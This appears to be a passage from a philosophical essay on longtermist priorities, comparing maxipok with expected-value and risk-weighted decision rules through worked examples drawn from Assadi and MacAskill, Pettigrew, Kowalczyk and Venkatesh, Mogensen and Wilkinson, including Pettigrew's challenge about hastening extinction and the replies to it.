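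The evidence from human experience is mixed. In one survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as the next. But perceived brightness, loudness and weight rise roughly with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and pleasure may behave similarly. Many people would probably prefer ten years as good as their best experiences to three days of the best possible experience followed by years of neutral ones. Ten years is about 1,200 times as long as three days, so the three days would be worth more only if the best possible experience were more than about 1,200 times as good as those people's best experiences. Human preferences may be a poor guide to minds designed for joy, and Assadi and MacAskill remain agnostic.

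Assadi and MacAskill think uncertainty itself counts against Dichotomy. Suppose that on one theory the future will be worth either 0 or 100, and on another every value between them is equally likely. Someone who gives each theory even odds should assign a 40% chance to a future worth between 10 and 90. If the stakes are much higher under the first theory, however, that theory could dominate the expected value. Assadi and MacAskill answer that the same reasoning would favour ever more extreme theories. If each successive theory has stakes 100 times higher but is less than 100 times less credible, the expected value grows without limit.

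### Does competition leave a middle?

Competition could push the future into the bottom cluster. *Beyond Existential Risk* counts a world in which evolution irrevocably erodes everything of value as an existential catastrophe. If cultural evolution were strong enough, competition could also force every surviving civilisation into the same form. Assadi and MacAskill doubt that competition could make one kind of society inevitable, because future people will probably understand these forces and could coordinate against them.

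That answer is adequate against Dichotomy, which requires near-certainty, but it is not a reason to expect coordination. The ten firms were trapped even though they understood their situation. Even if competition did lead everywhere to the same society, that society's value might be 40 rather than 0 or 100.

Rivals who divide space between them are a more direct threat to Dichotomy. If some use their territory well and others waste it, the total value can fall anywhere between nothing and the best possible. Suppose each group has an independent 30% chance of making its territory as good as possible and otherwise creates nothing of value. With equal shares, the expected value is 30% of the maximum however many groups there are, but the probabilities of different totals depend on the number of groups.

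| Number of groups | Expected value | Chance of more than 0 | Chance of 50 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 30 | 51% | 51% |
| 10 | 30 | 97% | 15% |
| 100 | 30 | almost 100% | less than 0.01% |

These worlds have equal expected utility. Under maxipok, having 100 groups is much better if any value at all makes an outcome acceptable, but much worse if an acceptable outcome must be worth at least 50. Bostrom's definition, which refers to a "drastic" loss of potential, doesn't specify which threshold is right.

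One reader of the paper argued that dividing space among a very large number of groups would support maxipok. In the last row, the total falls between 20 and 40 about 98% of the time. Surviving futures would all be worth much the same, and changing what one group did would barely affect the total, so the best remaining option might be to prevent extinction before the groups spread out. This is right about efforts aimed at a single group, but an effort that reached all 100 groups before they separated, and raised each one's chance of success from 30% to 33%, would move the likely totals from around 30 to around 33. Assadi and MacAskill have such early influence in mind when they suggest increasing the representation of better moral views before space settlement.

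### A wonderful world can still fall short

In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) argues that the average surviving future may be far below the best. He calls the chance of avoiding near-total loss this century *Surviving*, and the expected value of the future given survival *Flourishing*. His illustrative figures, which he says are close to his own views, are 80% and 10%. Eliminating all risk to survival would add 20% of 10, or 2 points. Making every surviving future as good as the best would add 80% of 90, or 72 points, which is 36 times as much. Raising Flourishing from 10% to 12.5% would add as much as eliminating the risk.

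These comparisons are about the size of the two problems, and no one proposes to solve either completely. MacAskill expects work on Flourishing to be less tractable than work on survival, which he regards as the best argument against his position. He concludes only that the two have roughly the same priority. He also thinks Flourishing is more neglected, because almost everyone already has selfish reasons to avoid a catastrophe in their own lifetime.

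In "No Easy Eutopia", an essay in the same series, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that one flaw can spoil an otherwise excellent future. They suggest treating the value of a future as the product of many factors. If there are ten factors and a civilisation scores 80% on each, its total is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If it scores 100% on nine and 10% on the last, its average score is 91% but its total is 10%.

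The present world provides an example of such a flaw. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the suffering of farmed animals may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing over recent centuries. If they are right, later wealth makes up for the spread of farming only if we leave animals out of the judgement.

Competition could cause some of these future flaws. If whoever arrives first can claim other star systems, control may go to the few people most willing and able to grab them. Digital minds might be property, and so live much worse lives than they could. Giving them votes would create a different risk, because a fast-growing digital population could soon outvote everyone else. That would be a disaster if human values have special importance.

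Other flaws could arise without competition. A civilisation that stayed in one solar system might be peaceful and happy but achieve less than a billionth of what a flourishing galaxy could. People might fill the universe with blissful machines when friendship and knowledge were what mattered, or pursue rich and meaningful lives when only pleasure mattered. The inhabitants of any of these worlds might approve of it, so their approval would not show that nothing had been lost.

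MacAskill and Moorhouse define quantities of value by gambles, so anyone who accepts this view must also accept that people should hope to exchange a future worth less than half of the best for an even chance of the best future or extinction. They accept that this isn't intuitively obvious when the future being exchanged is wonderful, and they add that hoping for a gamble is different from being entitled to impose it on others. Someone who finds even the hope absurd has a reason to think that value levels off, and therefore to keep maxipok.

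### Which worlds need saving?

Even two ways of preventing the same amount of risk may differ in value. *Which World Gets Saved* considers how good the future would be given that someone had just averted a particular catastrophe. If humanity is permanently prone to violence, a world war is more likely, and so is a poor future even if the war is averted. An asteroid strike is equally likely whether or not humanity is violent, so preventing one may save a better future on average.

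Suppose it is equally likely that humans will become peaceful, with a future worth 50, or remain violent, with a future worth 10. The average is 30. An asteroid has a 10% chance of ending either world, so stopping it adds 10% of 30, or 3, to the expected value. A war has a 2% chance of ending the peaceful world and an 18% chance of ending the violent one. The overall risk is again 10%, but preventing the war adds only 0.5 × 2% × 50 + 0.5 × 18% × 10, or 1.4. Under maxipok, preventing the war is as good as stopping the asteroid, because each lowers the chance of catastrophe by ten percentage points.

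MacAskill uses the same argument and adds that a world that needs saving is more likely to be uncoordinated. This matters for futures shaped by competition because states that narrowly avoid destroying one another may remain rivals. Saving such a world would be worth more if those states also learned to cooperate.

Commenters on Trammell's post gave reasons to expect a smaller difference. Nuclear wars can start by accident, and behaviour depends heavily on circumstances, so one near-disaster is limited evidence about how people will behave over millions of years.

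### Whether improvements last

Maxipok could be right even without Dichotomy if only catastrophes had permanent effects. The effects of wars, dictatorships and reforms might fade in time, while those of extinction would not. Suppose civilisation survives for a billion years, and an improvement raises the value of an acceptable future by 3 points for a million of them. Averaged over the billion years, the gain is 0.003 points. Since the chance of an acceptable future is 80%, the expected gain is 0.0024 points. Raising that chance by one percentage point is worth 0.3 points, which is 125 times as much.

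Assadi and MacAskill reply first that if the effects of everything but extinction fade, the right rule is to maximise the chance that civilisation survives at all, which is narrower than maxipok. This narrower rule would give no weight to preventing an AI takeover that killed every human, because a civilisation that began with humans would continue. Second, they think a permanent settlement of values, institutions or power is at least as likely this century as extinction. AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely by keeping exact copies of itself, and groups could hold their star systems forever if defence is easier than attack.

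Temporary power might become permanent in stages. A dictator with ten secure years could use them to find a way to stay in power for another twenty, and in that time acquire AI capable of preserving the regime.

Continued competition would weaken this case because it could erase improvements. Much of what Assadi and MacAskill hope to improve would therefore last only if competition had ended or a strong defensive advantage had made it harmless. Assadi named nearly the same conditions for avoiding an evolutionary future.

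### Judging a rule of thumb

In a comment on a summary of the paper, Owen Cotton-Barratt objects that a heuristic cannot be true or false. He argues that since no one expects a rule of thumb to be right every time, critics should ask how often maxipok gives good answers compared with other rules people might actually use. He thinks Assadi and MacAskill chose a very strong version of maxipok, which led them to attack an equally strong version of Dichotomy.

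He finds a weaker version more plausible. Most permanent settlements that move civilisation away from the best outcomes may leave it with less than 10% of the value it could have had. Those settlements would then be existential catastrophes, and maxipok would already be a reason to prevent them. He accepts exceptions, such as an even division of the universe between a civilisation that uses it well and one that does not. His version would cover a competitive future worth 5 but not one worth 40, so its relevance to competitive futures depends largely on which is more likely.

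Assadi and MacAskill propose that people work on "grand challenges", decisions that could change the expected value of the future by at least one part in a thousand. In the example with an expected value of 24, that means a change of 0.024, the same as adding 0.08 percentage points of safety. The proposal allows for everything that maxipok leaves out, but it is harder to apply. To decide whether a treaty on space passes the test, people would have to estimate how much better it would make the far future, and they may not even know whether its effect is good or bad.

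Suppose a project will change the average value of acceptable futures by 3 points, up or down, and its planners choose the right direction with probability q. The expected gain is 2.4 × (2q − 1), which exceeds the 0.3 gained from one extra percentage point of safety only if q is above about 56%. That is not much better than guessing, but planners might not reach it on questions such as the rights of digital minds. Maxipok is therefore more useful when it is harder to tell good trajectories from bad ones.

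In the discussion of *Which World Gets Saved*, one commenter expected that a proper analysis would justify focusing on existential risk as a simplification of maximising utility. A respondent found this plausible but said that, until someone had done the analysis, "properly analyze the considerations" was the better simplification. The respondent added that if doom might be near, most people could work on preventing catastrophes while a few did the thinking. One reason for this division of labour is that extinction would also end the thinking.

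Maxipok is also easier for competitors to agree on. Another reader of the paper observed that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to do things that would end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values to make permanent. Suppose two powers each score their own preferred future at 100, the other's at 20 and extinction at 0. Any plan to raise the average by favouring one power's values makes the other worse off, while both gain from reducing the risk of extinction. They could sign a treaty on that risk without agreeing on which values should shape the future.

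## Choosing cautiously when the future could be worse than extinction

The treaty example, like most of those before it, scored extinction at 0 and no outcome below that. But a future could be worse than extinction if most of the people in it had lives that were not worth living. Preventing extinction would then also be risky, because it could lead to such a future. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2022) argues that this risk can reverse the usual case for preventing extinction. His target is longtermism, the view that the most urgent priorities are to give humanity a long future and to make it a good one.

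In the abstract of the version published in 2024, Pettigrew presents the argument "not as an argument for hastening extinction, but as a challenge to longtermism". He expects many readers to conclude that something is wrong with the ethics or the theory of value that longtermists rely on, but he does not say whether they would be right.

### Three options and four futures

Pettigrew imagines a donor who can do nothing, give to a Happy Future Fund that reduces the risk of extinction, or give to a Quiet End Foundation that works towards a peaceful, painless end to humanity.

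| Future | Value | Probability if the donor does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Middling | 10¹¹ | about 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

One unit is a year of life at an extraordinary level of pleasure, so 10¹⁹ represents 10 billion people living that way for a billion years. Either donation changes the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000, and the other probabilities rise or fall in proportion.

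Giving to the Happy Future Fund raises expected utility by about a billion units. Saving a hundred young children from a fatal illness with the same money would add only about 7,000 years of life. The fund has the higher expected utility because the happy future is 100 times as likely as the miserable one, so a small increase in the probability of both does far more good than harm.

### Buchak's rule

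Pettigrew replaces expected utility with a rule developed by the philosopher Lara Buchak, called risk-weighted expected utility. Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*, writes it in a form that starts from the worst outcome. If x₁ is the worst outcome and xₙ the best, then

REU = u(x₁) + Σ r(pₖ) × [u(xₖ) − u(xₖ₋₁)], for k = 2, …, n

Here u is utility, pₖ is the probability of an outcome at least as good as xₖ, and r is a function expressing the chooser's attitude to risk. The formula takes the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by r(pₖ). The function rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², a 50% chance of an improvement counts as only 25%, so the worse outcomes matter more.

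Pettigrew's example is a birdwatcher who enjoys every new species equally. At one reserve she is certain to see 49, and at another she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second reserve has the higher expected utility, 50 against 49, but its score drops to 25 if the probabilities are squared. Unlike Bernoulli's pauper, she can be cautious even though the hundredth species gives her as much pleasure as the first.

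Some common choices are hard to explain without a rule of this kind. In the Allais paradox, which Mogensen describes, people typically prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. They also tend to prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. No assignment of utilities to the three prizes makes both choices maximise expected utility. But if $1 million has a utility of 1 and $5 million has a utility of 2, the squared rule gives scores of 1 and 0.99 for the first pair and 0.02 and 0.012 for the second, so the preferred option scores higher in both.

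### How caution reverses the advice

A simpler example with invented numbers shows the reversal. Suppose misery is worth −100, extinction 0 and a happy future 100, and happiness is always twice as likely as misery if humanity survives. The last column uses the square of the probability of doing at least as well as each outcome.

| Option | Misery | Extinction | Happy future | Expected utility | Risk-weighted value |
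|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make extinction certain | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Make extinction more likely | 5% | 85% | 10% | 5 | −8.75 |
| Leave things as they are | 10% | 70% | 20% | 10 | −15 |
| Prevent some extinction | 20% | 40% | 40% | 20 | −20 |
| Prevent all extinction | 33⅓% | 0% | 66⅔% | 33.3 | −11.1 |

The calculation of the risk-weighted value of leaving things as they are starts at −100. The 90% chance of at least avoiding misery counts as 81%, and the 20% chance of the happy future counts as 4%. Each step up is worth 100, so the total is −100 + 81 + 4 = −15. After some prevention, the same calculation gives −100 + 64 + 16 = −20.

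Expected utility rises with every reduction in the risk of extinction, while certain extinction is the best option under the cautious rule. Preventing all extinction is still better under that rule than leaving things as they are, because squaring takes less away from the happy future once survival is likely. In this example, prevention improves on the present only if it raises the chance of survival from 30% to more than 90%. A cautious donor could therefore reject a modest safety programme and support a very large one, but would still prefer certain extinction to either.

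Under maxipok, prevention is the better choice because it raises the chance of an acceptable outcome from 20% to 40%. It is also better under a strict risk analysis if extinction counts as a catastrophe, because the chance of extinction or misery falls from 80% to 60%. If only misery counts, the analyst should reject prevention because it raises the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 20%.

### What competition would have to do

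In Pettigrew's model, the reversal depends on how the rule treats small probabilities. His moderately cautious donor uses r(p) = p¹·⁵, so he values an even chance of 100 units of utility at about 35. The happy future has a 1 in 100,000 chance and gets a weight of about 1 in 32 million. The miserable future has a 1 in 10 million chance and gets a weight of about 1 in 7 million, almost five times as much, although it is 100 times less likely.

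The table below shows how likely misery must be for a small reduction in extinction risk to do more harm than good. It uses the values from the simpler example and assumes that the reduction raises the chances of happiness and misery by the same proportion.

| Chance of a happy future | Chance of misery needed under expected utility | Chance of misery needed under the squared rule |
|---|---|---|
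| 40% | 40% | 20% |
| 20% | 20% | 4.2% |
| 10% | 10% | 1.0% |
| 1% | 1% | 0.01% |

Suppose the chance of an evolutionary future is 12%, as in an earlier example, and the chance of a happy future is 20%. If competition were the only cause of misery, the squared rule would oppose prevention only if more than a third of evolutionary futures were miserable. If the chance of a happy future were 1%, fewer than one in a thousand would be enough. This cautious rule is therefore much more sensitive to the risk of misery when a happy future is less likely.

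The misery would also have to be extreme. If the miserable future were worth −10 instead of −100, and the happy future still had a 20% chance, the squared rule would favour a small reduction in extinction risk however likely misery was.

Many of the competitive futures in earlier sections would not be worse than extinction. Bostrom's economy of unconscious modules contains no suffering, so it is no worse. A future of emulations who were poor but found their lives worth living would be better than extinction. To produce Pettigrew's worst case, competition would have to sustain enormous numbers of conscious beings in lives worse than nothing and prevent anyone from changing this for a very long time.

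This could happen if suffering made workers more productive, or if relieving it cost their owners more than it earned them. Pettigrew points out that the average welfare of livestock has fallen sharply over the past few centuries while their numbers have risen greatly. He does not attribute this to competition, but a farmer who spends more on animal welfare than other farmers do has higher costs, and the animals cannot leave. Digital workers could be in the same position if their owners controlled them completely.

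That comparison is hard to turn into a probability, because nobody has observed an economy of digital minds and there is no direct evidence on whether its most productive workers would suffer. Pettigrew stipulates a 1 in 10 million chance of misery and suggests that it could come about if a small oligarchy enslaved everyone else. He makes happiness 100 times as likely as misery because longtermists often assume something similar, citing the great improvement in human welfare over the past thousand years. That trend is weak evidence about a future in which the competitors may not be human.

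Pettigrew tests whether his conclusion holds under other assumptions. For his moderately cautious donor, it holds whatever the initial probability of extinction. Counting animals and digital minds does not weaken it, since they could add as much to the miserable future as to the happy one. But art, science and other achievements might make the happy future better without making the miserable one worse. If they multiplied the happy future's value by more than about 2.5, this donor should support the Happy Future Fund instead. For a slightly more cautious donor, with r(p) = p¹·⁶, the factor would have to be about 8.

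### Whose attitude to risk?

So far the argument applies only to donors who are cautious themselves. Pettigrew extends it to everyone by arguing that people who choose on behalf of others should take those people's attitudes to risk into account. He imagines eight climbers roped together on a dangerous mountain. Their leader has to decide, without consulting them, whether to go on. She knows that five would risk serious injury for a chance of reaching the summit and three would not. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, which suggests that cautious people's attitudes should count for more.

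Buchak's own principle is stricter. She says that unless we know someone's attitude to risk, we should choose for them as if they had the most cautious reasonable attitude. Pettigrew thinks this goes too far, because a one-in-a-million chance that someone is very cautious should not determine our choice. He would combine the attitudes people probably have, giving extra weight to the cautious ones. Since most people are somewhat risk-averse, he expects the combined attitude to be cautious enough to favour the Quiet End Foundation, even when the donor is not risk-averse.

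Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, reply that there is little reason to adopt other people's attitudes to risk. If these attitudes are just personal judgements about how to pursue a goal, an impartial donor can disagree with them, as with other judgements. An elected representative or a legal proxy might have to defer to them, but most donors are neither. The leader of the climbers may have reason to turn back simply because the others have not agreed to a serious risk of injury.

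People's attitudes to risk might instead reflect what is really in their interests. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh show that this view also leads to problems. Suppose Ann and Bob both have the preferences found in the Allais paradox, and a government must choose between two policies.

| Policy | 1% chance | 1% chance | 98% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First policy | Ann small, Bob large | Ann small, Bob nothing | Ann small, Bob nothing |
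| Second policy | Ann large, Bob small | Ann nothing, Bob small | Ann small, Bob nothing |

Ann prefers the first policy because it guarantees her a small benefit. Bob also prefers it, because he would rather have a 1% chance of a large benefit than a 2% chance of a small one. But someone who doesn't care which of them gets which benefit should be indifferent between the policies, because under both there is a 1% chance that one person gets a large benefit and the other a small one, and a 99% chance that one gets a small benefit and the other nothing. If attitudes to risk reflected people's interests, the first policy would be better for both Ann and Bob but no better from an impartial point of view.

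Our choices also affect what attitudes to risk future people will have, which creates a further problem. In one of Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's examples, a person can have a child now or a different child later. The first would have an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life, and would grow up cautious. The second would certainly have a satisfactory life, but would grow up to love risk. Judged by the attitude of whichever child is born, the parent should have made the other choice. A policy that changed the course of competition could raise the same problem for whole populations, since selection also shapes attitudes to risk.

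Mogensen finds a related difficulty in combining people's attitudes to risk. Suppose two people each have a welfare of 5, and a coin flip would give one of them 11 and the other 0. Both use a cautious rule that squares probabilities. If we add up their welfare before applying the rule, the flip is better, because the total is certain to rise from 10 to 11. If we apply the rule to each person's prospects and then add the results, the flip is worse. Each person's even chance of 11 counts as only 2.75, so the flip scores 5.5, against 10 for leaving things alone.

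The second method does more to respect each person's attitude to risk, but it rejects an option that is certain to produce more total welfare. It therefore conflicts with consequentialism, which judges acts only by the value of their outcomes. Mogensen argues that it may also fail when a choice affects who will exist, as any choice about extinction does. It is unclear what level of welfare to assign under extinction to someone who will be born only if humanity survives. The first method can handle such choices, but Mogensen argues that respect for people's attitudes to risk cannot justify it. He knows of no way of combining people's prospects that avoids both problems.

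These objections are strong against Pettigrew's claim about everyone, but they do not refute his narrower claim about donors who are cautious themselves and add up welfare as he does.

### Making the surviving futures better

Even a very cautious donor may have better options than the Quiet End Foundation. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh point out that people can work directly against the causes of a miserable future, such as permanent totalitarianism, factory farming and war. In the simpler example, suppose a project cuts the chance of misery from 10% to 5%. The risk-weighted value rises from −15 to −5.75 if the other five percentage points go to extinction, and to −3.5 if they go to the happy future. The second result is better whatever the donor's attitude to risk.

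Safety work could also bring some of this improvement. Preventing some extinction gave a 20% chance of misery and a 40% chance of happiness, which scored −20. If the same programme also moved three percentage points from misery to happiness, it would score about −12.6, which is better than leaving things as they are. To score better than certain extinction, it would have to reduce the chance of misery to about 12% and raise the chance of happiness to 48%.

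Pettigrew anticipates part of this reply. The Quiet End Foundation could also spend some of its money on improving the futures that remain possible, so he compares the two charities assuming both do this. Fairly small improvements are then enough for his moderately cautious donor to prefer the Happy Future Fund, while more cautious donors still prefer the Quiet End Foundation unless the improvements are large. This comparison leaves out a third charity that would spend everything on preventing misery, which may be a better choice than either for the more cautious donors.

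Trying to cause extinction might also make misery more likely. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think voluntary extinction is unrealistic because it would require everyone to stop having children. Involuntary methods, such as war or reckless AI development, could fail and leave the survivors worse off. If an attempt raised the chance of extinction from 70% to 75% and the chance of misery from 10% to 12%, its risk-weighted value would be about −20.9, which is worse than doing nothing even for the cautious donor.

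Oddly, the cautious rule can also count against gaining an ability that its followers would be glad to use. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine two planets that have a 70% chance of both becoming utopias and will otherwise both become dystopias. A utopia is worth 100 and a dystopia −100. With squared probabilities, the gamble scores below 0 for either planet, so people on the first planet would choose extinction at some point. If they choose it now, the other planet's future scores −2. If they wait, there is an even chance that they will be able to reach the other planet and make it extinct too, which they would consider an improvement. But waiting scores −15.5, because the added chance of scoring 0 reduces the utopia's weight more than the dystopia's.

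### When the expected value is undefined

Expected utility has a different problem with extreme futures. Wilkinson (2022), in *The unexpected value of the future*, argues that the value of the future may have no expectation at all, even if no possible future has infinite value. His first illustration is the Pasadena game, which pays 2 with probability ½, −2 with probability ¼, 8/3 with probability ⅛, and so on. Multiplying each payoff by its probability produces the series

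1 − ½ + ⅓ − ¼ + …

The sum of the series approaches about 0.69 when the terms are added in this order. It approaches about 0.35 if each positive term is followed by two negative ones, and other orders can produce any total. A gamble's outcomes have no correct order, so the game has no expected value.

Wilkinson thinks the real future may have the same defect. In his model, civilisation spreads into isolated clusters that reproduce at least as fast as they die out. One disaster cannot destroy all of them, so the total number of years that the clusters survive could be enormous. Those years might also be good or bad on average. He derives a probability density for the total value v of

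p(v) = a / (|v| × √|v|)

for large good and bad values, where a is a constant. Under this formula, making an outcome 100 times as good makes it only 10 times less likely that the future will be at least that good. The good outcomes therefore contribute more and more to the sum without limit. The bad outcomes do the same in the other direction, and infinity minus infinity is undefined.

Wilkinson replies that nobody knows that growth must end, even though the expansion of space limits how far any civilisation can spread, and that physicists have not excluded possibilities such as creating new universes. If the model has any probability above zero of being right, the overall expectation is undefined. Expected value could then no longer rank saving a child's life above doing nothing. This problem did not arise in the earlier examples because they gave every future a limited value.

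To repair the theory, Wilkinson proposes to trim both ends of the distribution. Let v(P) be the value below which a fraction P of the probability lies. The value of an option is then

lim (ε → 0) ∫ v(P) dP, from P = ε to P = 1 − ε

This method ignores the best and worst outcomes, each with probability ε, averages the rest, and then shrinks ε towards zero. Other theories trim outcomes beyond some fixed size, such as a million above or below zero, so their results can depend on where the scale puts zero. Trimming equal probabilities from each end avoids this dependence. To compare two options, Wilkinson applies the same procedure to the difference between their values at each P. If saving a child adds 1 to every outcome, the difference is 1 at every P, so saving the child is better by exactly 1.

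The repair restores longtermism in what Wilkinson calls an even stronger form. It also makes the sign of the future's value extremely important. As ε shrinks, the trimmed value of survival grows without limit if large good outcomes are even slightly more likely than equally large bad ones, and falls without limit if they are slightly less likely. Wilkinson expects the good ones to be more likely, because future civilisations will probably try to make their descendants happy and will often succeed. But selection can produce results that nobody intended, so this reason is weaker for a future shaped by evolution.

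### Wilkinson's argument for risk aversion

Wilkinson also considers accepting sensitivity to risk. If the utility of an outcome grows much more slowly than its value, extreme outcomes no longer dominate the sum. One function that makes the expectation defined takes the fourth root of each value's size and keeps its sign, so a future worth 10,000 has a utility of 10 and one worth −10,000 has a utility of −10. Someone who wants to compare real options therefore has a reason to be risk-averse about very large gains.

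Someone with the same utility function seeks risk when facing very large losses. A certain future worth −10¹⁵ has a utility of about −5,600. An even chance of −10¹⁶ or 0 has a higher expected utility, −5,000, although its expected misery is five times as great. Under this function, each additional unit of misery counts for less, whereas Pettigrew's donor gives the worst futures extra weight. Wilkinson's argument for risk aversion therefore does not support the Quiet End Foundation.

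Wilkinson doubts the argument himself. It seems wrong to choose an attitude to risk just because it avoids an undefined sum, and the attitude would lose its justification if the universe turned out not to create that problem. He also thinks there are powerful independent arguments for risk neutrality in moral choices. Buchak's rule could avoid the undefined sum only with changes that he expects its supporters to find arbitrary.

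### Risk analysis without the sum

Kaplan and Garrick's form of risk analysis does not need an expected value, because the probabilities that make up a risk curve exist even in Wilkinson's model. If one option's curve is lower than another's at every level of damage, the analyst can call that option less risky without calculating an expected value.

The choice is difficult when the curves cross, as they do in the simpler example. Preventing some extinction lowers the chance of an outcome at least as bad as extinction from 80% to 60%, but raises the chance of misery from 10% to 20%. A catastrophe threshold would settle the choice, but if it were set at misery, a 1% chance of a million miserable years would count as just as bad as a 1% chance of a billion.

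An analyst who wants to distinguish those two cases has to give more weight to the longer misery. If the weight grows in proportion to the amount of misery, and the amount has no limit, Wilkinson's problem returns. Capping the weight would keep the sum finite, but all amounts of misery above the cap would then count the same.
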